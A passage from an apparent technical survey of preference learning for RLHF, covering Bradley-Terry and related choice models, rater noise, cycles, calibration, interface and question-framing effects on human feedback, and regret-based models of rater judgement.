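The parameter λ is the inverse of the spread of the rater's errors. If answer A's utility is 1.10 higher than the other answer's, a rater with λ = 1 prefers A 75% of the time, one with λ = 2 prefers it 90% of the time, and one with λ = 0 chooses at random. A negative λ describes someone who reliably picks the worse answer, perhaps because they misread the instructions.

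The Bradley-Terry formula no longer holds when such raters are pooled without the parameter. Suppose half the raters have λ = 2 and half have λ = 0, and that A is 1.10 above B and B is 1.10 above C. The pooled raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply along a chain, so the raters should prefer A to C 84% of the time. The actual figure is 74%, and no pair could exceed 75%, because half the raters answer at random. The pooled answers still put the three options in the right order, but they give the wrong distances between them.

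Estimating λ takes many comparisons from each rater. Even if the utilities were known, 40 comparisons at a utility difference of 1.10 would give a rater with λ = 1 a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 1.65. Comparisons between equally good answers add no information about λ, since every rater splits evenly on them. A low estimate can also reflect unusual taste rather than carelessness. A careful rater who likes short answers, in a group that likes long ones, will get a low or negative λ, so a developer who gives less weight to apparently unreliable raters will also give less weight to minority preferences.

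### What comparisons cannot determine

As with the basketball teams, comparisons do not determine the zero point of the scores. A reward model has this problem separately for every prompt, because raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt. One could add 5 to the score of every answer to a medical question, and nothing to the answers to requests for poems, without changing any predicted choice. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that, for features, the data identify only the weights that affect the difference between two answers. The topic of the prompt is the same for both answers, so its effect cancels.

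A developer who blocks every answer that scores below zero, or who drops prompts whose answers score badly, relies on each prompt's zero point, which comparisons between answers to the same prompt do not determine. Comparisons across prompts would put the scores on a common scale, and Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting each comparison to a single prompt. Some of these comparisons would be odd, though, such as whether a good poem is better than a good diagnosis.

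The unit of measurement is arbitrary too. Doubling every λ and halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the modeler must fix one rater's λ, or the average λ, at 1. Utilities are then measured relative to the noise in that rater's choices, or in an average rater's. A difference of 2 can therefore reflect a large gap in quality in one dataset and a small gap that careful raters usually noticed in another. Finally, the comparisons must connect all the options. If raters never compare any option in one group with any option in another, each group has its own zero point and the data can't determine a joint ranking.

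### Buses, typos and cycles

Luce's model obeys his choice axiom, also called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The car and the two buses now have equal strengths, so the model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each. More plausibly, half will still drive and the bus riders will split between the two colours. The model goes wrong because it treats the errors for the two buses as independent, when a person who dislikes one bus will dislike the other.

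Comparisons of two options would not reveal this failure. Commuters split evenly between car and red bus, between car and blue bus, and between the two buses, so equal scores fit all three results perfectly. The scores mispredict only the choice among all three options.

If the near-duplicates differ slightly in quality, the model fails even when raters compare only two answers at a time. Suppose there are two copies of an answer, one with a typo, and a third answer in a different style. Raters prefer the clean copy to the flawed one 95% of the time, because nothing else distinguishes them, but split evenly between the third answer and either copy. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the clean copy a 79% chance against the flawed one, instead of 95%, and a 66% chance against the third answer, instead of 50%.

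This example violates a property that Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The property holds for Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's model and any similar model that depends on a difference of scores.

Cycles are a more drastic violation. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, with equal numbers of comparisons. A fitted Bradley-Terry model always matches each option's total wins, a property that Hamilton and colleagues call the retrodictive criterion. Here each option wins half of its comparisons overall, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the true probabilities, and more data will not remove the difference.

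According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons: A may be more accurate than B, B clearer than C, and C more concise than A. Pooling raters' choices can also create cycles, even when every rater is consistent. Three equal groups of raters who rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B produce the proportions above. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles in language models' own choices.

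It is hard to know how common cycles are in the data behind reward models. In a typical reward-modeling dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so no cycle can show up. A Bradley-Terry ranking of chatbots, by contrast, can draw on many comparisons per chatbot. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models.

### Richer models and their costs

The nested logit model handles the buses by grouping similar options and letting their errors be partly shared. A parameter μ between 0 and 1 measures how independent the errors within a group are. If all the options are equally attractive, the two buses together get a share of 2^μ / (1 + 2^μ). This share is two thirds when μ = 1, as in Luce's model, 59% when μ = 0.5, and close to one half as μ approaches 0. Grouping also handles the typo, because small differences count for more within a group.

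The mixed logit model lets tastes vary between people. Each person follows Luce's model with their own utilities, and the modeler averages the choice probabilities over the population. If half the commuters nearly always drive and half nearly always take a bus, the new bus takes riders almost entirely from the existing one. Factor models give this variation a simple structure in which each option has a few hidden qualities, each person has a weight for every quality, and the person's utility for an option is the weighted sum of its qualities.

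A Gaussian process model uses the Bradley-Terry formula without assuming a particular form for utility, such as a weighted sum of known features. It starts with a probability distribution over smooth utility functions and narrows it with each comparison. In the version in Stanford's lecture slides, uncertainty is greater where comparisons are sparse. The computation at each step grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, so doubling the items makes each step take about eight times as long.

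General preference models score pairs of options instead of giving each option a single score. They assign a number s(A, B) to each pair, require that s(B, A) = −s(A, B), and predict that A wins with probability σ(s(A, B)). *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version that computes s from several learned numbers per option. This version can represent a cycle. For example, if A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle and s is 0.8 times the sine of the angle from one to the next, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each about two thirds of the time.

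| Model | Duplicate bus | Cycles in pooled data | Data it needs | Loss of interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | Yes, if the groups are right | No | Choices within and across groups | Someone has to define the groups |
| Mixed logit | Yes | Yes | Several choices per person | No single score for the population |
| Factor model | Yes | Yes | Many choices per person | The hidden qualities have no names |
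| Gaussian process with Bradley-Terry | No | No | Useful features for each item | No short list of weights |
| General preference model | Makes no prediction for three options | Yes | Comparisons of many different pairs | There may be no best option |

Less restrictive models can require much more data. Fang and colleagues count n − 1 free parameters in a Bradley-Terry model of n options and n(n − 1)/2 in an unrestricted table of pairs. With 100 options, the Bradley-Terry model has 99 parameters and the table has 4,950. For models in which raters' preferences differ, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states a proposition that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the hidden distribution of preferences and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

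### What the scores mean when the model is wrong

Real data violate the Bradley-Terry model. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested it on seven games and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two language models. For the games, they estimated scores from one part of the data and checked whether adding those scores to a model fitted on the rest improved its predictions. If Bradley-Terry were true, the extra scores would add only noise. The test, with a variant for Chatbot Arena, rejected Bradley-Terry on all eight datasets. With more than a million votes, however, a test can detect departures from the model that are too small to matter.

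Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that even when no scores reproduce the true choice probabilities exactly, Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to them in average KL divergence. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data, so the scores depend on how the pairs were collected as well as on people's preferences.

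In the cycle, suppose raters compare A with B 400 times and the other two pairs 100 times each. Their preferences are unchanged, but the scores are no longer equal. The best fit ranks A first, C second and B third, even though raters prefer C to A and B to C. It gives A a 61% chance of beating B. This ranking results from how often each pair was compared, which a reader could not tell from the scores.

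*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a score that avoids this dependence. The method first estimates the log-odds for every pair, then finds the scores whose differences come closest to them, weighting all pairs equally. In the example, it gives A, B and C equal scores however many times raters compare each pair. However, it needs a good estimate for every pair, including those that raters rarely saw.

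Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right if, for a given prompt, the preferred answers come from one distribution and the rejected answers come independently from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among the preferred answers to its probability among the rejected ones. Developers can meet this condition by taking the "good" answers from a strong model and the "bad" ones from a weak model. The formula will then fit perfectly even if no person made a choice, so a good fit is not evidence that people have such scores in mind. If a developer instead makes each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent and the Bradley-Terry model may well be wrong.

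One simulation used choice probabilities altered to violate the model without changing its best-fitting scores. After 131,072 comparisons, the estimated scores were close to their target both with and without the alteration. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points without the alteration and 6.6 with it. More data made the estimated scores more precise, but even the best-fitting scores could only approximate the altered probabilities.

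The same work tests how well scores carry over to new comparisons. The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, one trained on the SHP dataset 78%, and two trained on safety-related data 74% and 75%. They attribute the weak results of the safety data largely to low "connectivity", meaning that the training comparisons did not cover the differences between answers that mattered in the test. This supports their theory only modestly, because they used just four datasets and the test labels came from another reward model, not people.

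*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes a practical check of the Bradley-Terry model. The check compares how well the fitted model and the plain win rate for each pair predict held-out comparisons. If the win rates predict better, the model is probably wrong. The check has little power when most pairs have only a few comparisons, because the win rates are then too noisy to predict better than even a wrong model.

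### Probabilities that can be trusted

Some uses of a choice model need accurate probabilities. A developer may want to know whether 95% of people would prefer an answer or only 55%, since the second case calls for caution or for offering more than one answer. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of calibration from single events to rankings. A model may be calibrated for pairs, for the top few places, or for whole rankings, and calibration for pairs does not guarantee calibration for whole rankings.

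When the six possible rankings of three items are equally likely, each has probability 1/6. A model that instead assigns 1/3 to one ranking, 1/3 to its reverse and 1/12 to each of the other four still correctly predicts 50% for every pair. Pairwise tests would therefore never reveal that its probability for every full ranking is wrong.

Plackett-Luce models were generally poorly calibrated on two real datasets, about films and politics. So were Mallows models, which make a ranking less probable the further it is from a central one. Separate classifiers for each pair were the best calibrated on pairs, but lost that calibration when the researchers converted their outputs into Plackett-Luce strengths, as one would expect if the pairs do not fit a single scale.

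Thies and colleagues then examined reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where a model must pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip can ruin a mathematical answer, so confidence tracks correctness less well there. Calibration on such a benchmark is measured by how often the model picks the designated best answer, so it does not establish that a predicted 70% matches the share of people who would agree.

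### When a wrong model still ranks well

Sun and colleagues respond to critics of the Bradley-Terry model by arguing that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. If a system generates ten answers and shows the one with the highest score, any transformation of the scores that preserves their order selects the same answer. On this view, the exact probabilities and the shape of the error distribution hardly matter. They propose a simpler training objective that uses ordinary binary classifiers, and compare it with Bradley-Terry in more than 12,000 runs with six language models and two datasets.

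The Bradley-Terry model can have the wrong formula and still rank options correctly if a consistent order exists and the comparisons are balanced, meaning that every pair is compared equally often. With balanced comparisons, as in Zermelo's balanced tournaments, the model ranks options by total wins. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a better option does at least as well as a worse one against every rival, so it also has at least as many wins.

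Unbalanced comparisons remove this protection. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D. Each option beats the next 60% of the time, A also beats C 60% of the time, and both A and B beat D 90% of the time. These preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose also that raters compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. The odds of A over D, inferred through C, are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while the odds of B over D are 9. The model predicts that B beats A 80% of the time, when A actually beats B 60% of the time. It also fits all three observed pairs exactly, so testing it on held-out comparisons of those pairs would not reveal the error. Tang and colleagues warn of this kind of failure in Elo ratings, which can produce inconsistent orders under arbitrary matchmaking even when the underlying preferences are transitive.

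A wrong model can also predict better than a more flexible one when data are scarce. Tang and colleagues compared Elo with plain win rates for each pair and with a rating that gives each competitor several numbers and can represent cycles. The table shows each method's average loss when predicting the next result in four of their datasets. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

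| Dataset | Comparisons per competitor | Elo | Several numbers each | Win rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

With only a few dozen games per player, the flexible models have too little data to estimate their extra parameters. The card game Hearthstone has enough data for them to predict better than a single score. Chatbot Arena has about as many comparisons per pair as Hearthstone, roughly 180 on average, but there the flexible models predict no better. This suggests that a single score loses little for predicting votes between whole chatbots. It may still be inadequate for individual answers, where one vote may depend on accuracy and the next on tone.

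Order alone is also not enough for reinforcement learning, which averages scores. If a poor, a good and an excellent answer score 0, 2 and 3, a policy that always produces the good answer averages 2, while one that produces the poor and the excellent answer equally often averages 1.5. If the good answer scores 1 instead, the order is unchanged, but the second policy now has the higher average, 1.5 against 1. Which policy training favours therefore depends on the spacing between the scores, and in a Bradley-Terry model that spacing depends on the assumed distribution of people's errors.

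## How the question and the interface shape the answer

Experiments on decision-making show that people's answers depend on the question and the interface as well as on what people value. This gives good reason to doubt the assumption in choice models that utilities exist before anyone asks about them. On that assumption, the wording of a question and the layout of a screen can make an answer noisier, but they can't change the preference behind it.

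### Preferences formed by the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose one gamble from each of several pairs, and later to put a price on each gamble separately. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many participants chose the safer gamble but named a higher price for the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer gamble.

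Fixed utilities cannot explain this preference reversal, because people would then choose the gamble with the higher utility and also put the higher price on it. The usual explanation is that people adapt their method to the question. A price is an amount of money, so when people set one, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward by too little. When they choose between gambles, they focus more on the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments had been careless, but in 1979 they found the same reversals with real money at stake.

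Slovic drew the general conclusion in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no stored preference to report, so they construct one when asked, using whatever method the task suggests. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) cites later work by Lichtenstein and Slovic on this point and contrasts it with the usual assumption in RLHF that raters answer rationally.

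Some preferences are much more stable than others. A rater who knows who the president of South Africa is will prefer the accurate answer under almost any wording of the question. But a rater choosing between a warm condolence letter and a dignified one may have no settled view, and may choose differently when asked which letter is better than when asked which they would send.

The choice of buttons affects the learned scores even when the raters' opinions stay the same. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, and 45 prefer A, 15 prefer B and 40 see no difference. If the screen has only two buttons and the undecided raters split evenly, A wins 65% of the choices, and its Bradley-Terry score is 0.62 higher than B's. If the screen also has a "no difference" button and the researchers drop those answers, A wins 75% and its score is 1.10 higher.

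### What each kind of answer conveys

Comparisons are only one way for people to give feedback. The table sets out the main alternatives.

| Feedback | What it conveys | Cost to the person | A common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which of two options is better | Low | A guess between equal options counts as a preference |
| Ranking | The order of several options | Reading all of them | A forced order among near-equals counts as real |
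| Rating | A position on a scale | Low for each item | One person's 70 counts as equal to another's |
| Written comment | Reasons, and what is missing | High | Silence about a feature counts as approval |
| Correction | A better option, and where the fault was | High, and it takes skill | Everything the person left alone counts as right |
| Click | Which option attracted someone | None beyond normal use | An option nobody saw counts as rejected |
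| Viewing time | How long something held attention | None beyond normal use | Confusion counts as interest |

A ranking of four answers orders six pairs, but it gives less information than six independent comparisons. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows. The Plackett-Luce model avoids counting the same judgement twice by treating the ranking as three successive choices.

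Ratings can show that every answer to a prompt is bad, whereas a comparison shows only which answer the rater prefers. Ratings could therefore help set the zero point for each prompt, which comparisons leave undetermined. But raters use scales differently, as Bradley's tasters did, and the same rater's use of the scale may drift over a session.

Comments and corrections give the most detail. If someone changes "the meeting is on Tuesday" to "the meeting is on Thursday", the edit shows both the error and the right answer, while a comparison would only show that the second sentence is better. But people will rarely make that effort for thousands of outputs, and those who do may not be typical users.

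Clicks are plentiful but depend heavily on what the system displayed. Suppose that 10% of visitors click the top item on a page and 4% click an item further down. If only 40% of visitors scroll far enough to see the lower item, then 10% of those who saw it clicked it, so the two items are equally attractive. Viewing time has a similar weakness, since a page may stay open because the reader enjoys it, can't understand it, or has left the room.

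*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, written in 2022 and published in 2026) directly compared ratings, pairs and rankings. Participants worked with a system that summarized news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. In each round, the system proposed results and used the participant's feedback to choose its next settings. Participants could stop after the first few rounds if they were satisfied. Otherwise, the task ended after 20 rounds.

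The analysis covers 360 people, with 30 for each combination of task and interface. The six interfaces were:

- a slider for rating one result at a time
- a choice between two results, with ties allowed
- a separate slider for each of several results
- a ranking of several results without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a ranking on labelled levels from "terrible" to "excellent", which also records the gaps between results

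In both tasks, people who rated one result at a time needed significantly more rounds than people who chose between two. Rankings took longer per round than pairs because there was more to read, but in the text task the time per result did not differ detectably between pairs and rankings with ties. Ranking four summaries takes about as much reading time as comparing them in two pairs, but it puts all four in order instead of producing only two comparisons.

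People in the study also adapted their answers to the options the interface gave them. In the text task, those who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could declare ties. Some of those ticks probably meant that two summaries were equally good. The software that chose the next settings discarded both ties and "I don't know" answers.

Ou and colleagues recommend the ranking on labelled levels, but their evidence for it is mixed. For photographs, the system's estimate of how much users valued its results was higher with this interface than with pairs or the other two rankings. They claim the same advantage for text, but there the difference from the other rankings is not significant (p = 0.78 and 0.39), and the estimate for pairs is higher. The satisfaction figures for text also conflict. In the averages given in the paper's prose, rankings with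 ties score higher than pairs (73.7 against 63.8 out of 100), but in the fitted model pairs score higher (69.3 against 59.3). The study supports avoiding single ratings and allowing ties more clearly than it supports any one kind of ranking.

### Several kinds of answer in one model

The standard way to combine comparisons, ratings and clicks is to give every option one utility and each kind of feedback its own formula for how that utility produces an answer. Comparisons follow the logistic formula. A rating is the utility multiplied by the rater's own scale, plus the rater's own offset and an error. A correction counts as a comparison that the edited version won. The developer then fits the utilities to all the answers together by maximum likelihood.

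The calculation is straightforward, but there is no generally accepted way to set the relative weights. Suppose a comparison has a reliability λ of 1 and a click has a λ of 0.1. The information in an answer grows with the square of λ, so a click carries about a hundredth as much information as a comparison. A million clicks still carry about as much information as 10,000 comparisons. If people click on sensational headlines that they later regret reading, and the model leaves this out, the clicks will outweigh 1,000 careful comparisons, and more clicks will only make the wrong estimate more precise.

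Comments and corrections raise a different problem, because a choice model needs to know which options a person had. Someone who rewrites a sentence has picked one of countless possible edits. They never considered most of them, and the researcher has to guess which ones they did consider.

Preference reversals are harder to deal with than either of these problems. If people choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher, no single utility function fits both kinds of answer. A single function fitted to both will be a compromise that depends on how many prices and choices the researchers collected. A separate function for each kind of question would fit better, but the developer would then have to decide which one the system should maximize.

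Ou and colleagues use labelled levels to collect a rating and a ranking in one action, which ensures that the two agree, but the software that chose the next settings used only the ranking. Ratings and rankings from the same person also share that person's mistakes, so a model that treats them as independent will be overconfident.

### What raters judge when events unfold over time

In robotics and games, raters often compare two short clips of behaviour. They might judge the outcome in each clip or how well the system acted, and the two judgments can differ. For example, a lottery winner has had a good outcome, but buying the ticket was probably a poor decision.

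The usual model assumes that raters compare accumulated reward, the sum of the rewards within each clip, and applies the logistic function to the difference. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters compare regret instead, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain results, it is

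regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the system could still collect from a given position. Suppose that every step costs 1 and a vehicle starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal. Its reward is −2 and V(end) is −3, so its regret is 0. In the other clip it takes two steps away. Its reward is again −2, but V(end) is −7, so its regret is 4. The accumulated-reward model predicts that raters will split evenly between the clips. The regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the first.

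To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two. Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The researchers had set the rewards, so they could calculate both quantities for every clip.

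The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for accumulated reward and 0.69 for always predicting 50%. The two models' losses correspond to probabilities of about 57% and 54% for the answers people chose. The difference is modest, and neither model predicts individual answers well.

The choice of model mattered more for training. Both models produced near-optimal driving when trained on large shares of the data, but the regret model did so more often with small shares. The accumulated-reward model had an advantage in this test, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, it had produced driving worse than random moves.

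Part of the trouble is that these comparisons don't set a zero point for reward. If every step's reward goes up by 2, a reward of −1 becomes +1, and the best plan is now to drive around forever. The difference in accumulated reward between two clips of equal length stays the same, so the change can't be detected from comparisons of accumulated reward. Regret does change, because it depends on which plan is best.

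A developer can also fit the accumulated-reward model to answers that people based on regret. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the result approximates each action's advantage, which measures how much worse the action is than the best one available, rather than a reward. Because the best action always has an advantage of zero, even in a hopeless position, these values can be used to choose the next action but not to distinguish good situations from bad ones.

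The researchers had taught participants in the grid experiment what to value only minutes earlier, so the result may not carry over to goals people already have. The result also matters less for chatbots trained on single answers, where the two models are largely the same. The regret model also assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour, which is unrealistic when they lack expertise.

#### What raters believe about the system

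Regret compares behaviour with the best that any system could do. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that raters instead consider how well this particular system will probably do. They describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The short road is better for a flawless driver, so a rater who overestimates the car will choose that road and may train the car to drive off the cliff.

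They simulated this problem on a small grid with a cliff. The simulated drivers made random moves at different rates, and the simulated raters held different beliefs about those rates. When half the driver's moves were random, raters who knew this produced an average score of −7.36, against −8.45 for raters who assumed perfect driving. When the driver was perfect, accurate raters produced 7.92, against 3.47 for raters who expected half its moves to be random. But when 10% of the moves were random, raters who assumed perfect driving did better than accurate ones, 3.11 against 1.47.

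They then tested whether people's beliefs affect their answers. They recruited 259 people, kept the 146 who passed their checks, and analysed 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a video of a self-driving car that obeyed the law and overtook safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. The third group saw no video. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips of lawful driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

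People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than people who had seen the safe driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). A delta of 0.31 means that, in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crashes gave the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the other person did. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the evidence for an effect comes only from comparing the two video groups.

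There are two reasons for caution. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, on the grounds that low confidence often reflects inattention. But low confidence may also reflect honest doubt about what the car can do, which is the subject of the study. The crashes may also have made participants warier of driving in general, not just of this car. GPT-4 scored their written remarks about the car's skills as more negative after the crash video, which suggests that their beliefs about the car did change, though they may have become warier in general as well.

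### Changing how raters answer

If people do not answer in the way a choice model assumes, researchers can look for a better model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of delivery task. They tried to get people to judge by either accumulated reward or regret, and compared each group with a control group. The table shows whether the answers came closer to the intended model.

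| Change | People per group | Toward accumulated reward | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Train them, then switch to a new task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

The display is only a proof of concept, because it requires researchers to already know the rewards they are trying to learn. Rewording the question is the easiest change. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

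Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider the rewards in the clip together with the prospects at its end, including any luck along the way. The answers did not move significantly toward this way of judging, but did move significantly toward regret.

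The groups were small, and the statistical tests used individual answers, rather than people, as the unit of analysis. Ten people who judge 50 pairs each give 500 answers, but if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, those 500 provide only about as much information as 85 independent answers. The reported p-values are therefore probably too low. The finding that displays and training change answers would likely remain significant after a correction. The effect of wording on accumulated reward, with nine people per group and p just under 0.05, might not.

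Closer agreement with a preference model did not always produce a better system. People trained to judge by accumulated reward followed that model closely, but the rewards inferred from their answers led to worse driving than those inferred from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to features of the reward that judgments by accumulated reward cannot identify, such as its zero point. They still conclude that all the training improved the learned rewards, which their own results contradict.

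#### Does this impose preferences?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that training raters to fit a model changes how they express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. They therefore reject the objection that it teaches people to want whatever the algorithm can handle. Someone who wants the van to earn as much as possible can report which clip earned more or which clip showed better driving, and their goal is the same either way.

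The experiments support this reply in one respect. The researchers had told participants what everything was worth, so the researchers could score the resulting driving against those values, and it improved in most conditions. But because the researchers assigned the values, the experiments can't show whether training would change values that people already hold. Someone comparing two condolence letters has no such score to consult. If the rater forms a preference in response to the question, there may be no earlier preference for the training to leave unchanged.

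Training might help raters express their preferences, or it might change those preferences. Researchers could test this by asking untrained people to choose between two finished systems, one based on trained raters' answers and one based on untrained raters' answers. If the untrained people prefer the first system, the training probably helped raters express something that other people share. If only the trained raters prefer it, the training probably changed what they wanted.

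Untrained raters are not a neutral standard either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others (2024 and 2025) in which people often changed their answers when they believed their answers would train a system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system the norms they wanted it to have. Developers may therefore get a different dataset if they tell raters the purpose of their work.

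Dandekar and colleagues distinguish calibration, which means showing raters a representative sample of what the system does, from manipulation, which means hiding its failures to get the desired answers. This distinction works well for beliefs about a system, which can be true or false. It helps less with the wording of a question, because "immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making" are both legitimate things to ask about. The developer should at least record which question raters answered and avoid presenting the result as their general preference.

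Asking both questions may be better still. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting a separate dataset for each and learning from both. The two kinds of answer would complement each other because the researchers would know which question each answer responds to. In the lottery example, answers about outcomes would show that winning is better than losing, and answers about decisions would show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

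### Agreement, fatigue and the pull of style

Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% for three large projects, but some of that agreement is due to chance. Two raters who choose at random between two options agree half the time. If every rater has the same probability p of choosing option A, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 63% when p is 0.75 and 77% when p is about 0.87. An agreement rate of 63% could therefore occur even if three quarters of raters preferred the same option in every pair.

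If answer A wins 75% of comparisons, the split can come from careless raters or from careful raters with different tastes. Asking people the same question twice helps to tell these apart. If every rater has a 75% chance of choosing A each time, raters will repeat their earlier answers only 63% of the time. If the split comes from different tastes, nearly everyone will repeat theirs. Researchers should leave some time between the two questions and swap the positions of the answers, so that people can't just repeat a click they remember.

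Instructions leave room for disagreement too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and others (2025), who found that raters have wide discretion in interpreting principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often vary. Even raters who read the instructions carefully may disagree about whether it is more helpful to answer a medical question in full or to send the person to a doctor.

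Fatigue makes answers less consistent. If it halves a rater's λ, a 75% preference falls to 63%, and the options look more alike. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains why teaching people to calculate regret had no effect on their answers in a new task. Those participants reported significantly more trouble concentrating than people who had learned the simpler sum of rewards. However, the control group's answers were already close to the regret model, which left little room for improvement. Repeating a few early questions at the end of a session would measure fatigue directly, and randomizing the order of questions would stop it from always affecting the same items.

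Screening removes some careless answers, but it can also exclude many participants. Dandekar and colleagues kept 56% of the people they recruited, and Ou and colleagues kept 57%. Ou and colleagues excluded, among others, anyone who spent less than three seconds on a round of summaries. That rule is hard to dispute, but stricter filters are riskier because they can also remove fast readers and people who are honestly unsure. Results from heavily screened groups may also look better than those from a commercial project that keeps most of its raters.

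Style can influence even careful raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write answers in more and less assertive tones. Raters found fewer factual errors in the assertive answers than those answers contained. Asking a separate question about accuracy therefore doesn't remove the effect of tone. Raters also need a source to check against, or enough time to find one.

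A preference for longer answers is harder to classify, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers can ask raters to compare an answer with a padded version that adds words but no information. If the padded version wins 60% of the time, a short answer that beats an equally short rival 70% of the time would beat a padded version of that rival only 61% of the time. Statistical adjustments can remove some of this effect afterwards, but they need an estimate of its size, which comparisons with padded answers provide.

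## Choosing which comparisons to collect

Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 pairs, so a project with 10,000 such prompts could ask raters about 1.2 million pairs. It can usually afford only a small fraction of them. The simplest approach is to choose pairs at random. Active learning uses the comparisons collected so far to choose the next pair, which saves money if some comparisons are much more informative than others.

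### How much one comparison reveals

In a linear reward model, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features. Let x be the list of differences between two answers' features, and p the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer. The Fisher information, which measures how much the comparison narrows the uncertainty about the weights, is

p(1 − p) x xᵀ

The outer product x xᵀ is a table of the products of every pair of entries in x. It shows which weights, or combinations of weights, the comparison helps to estimate. When feature differences are equal, the amount of information depends only on p(1 − p), so a pair at p = 0.5 carries about five times as much information as one at p = 0.95 (0.25 against 0.0475).

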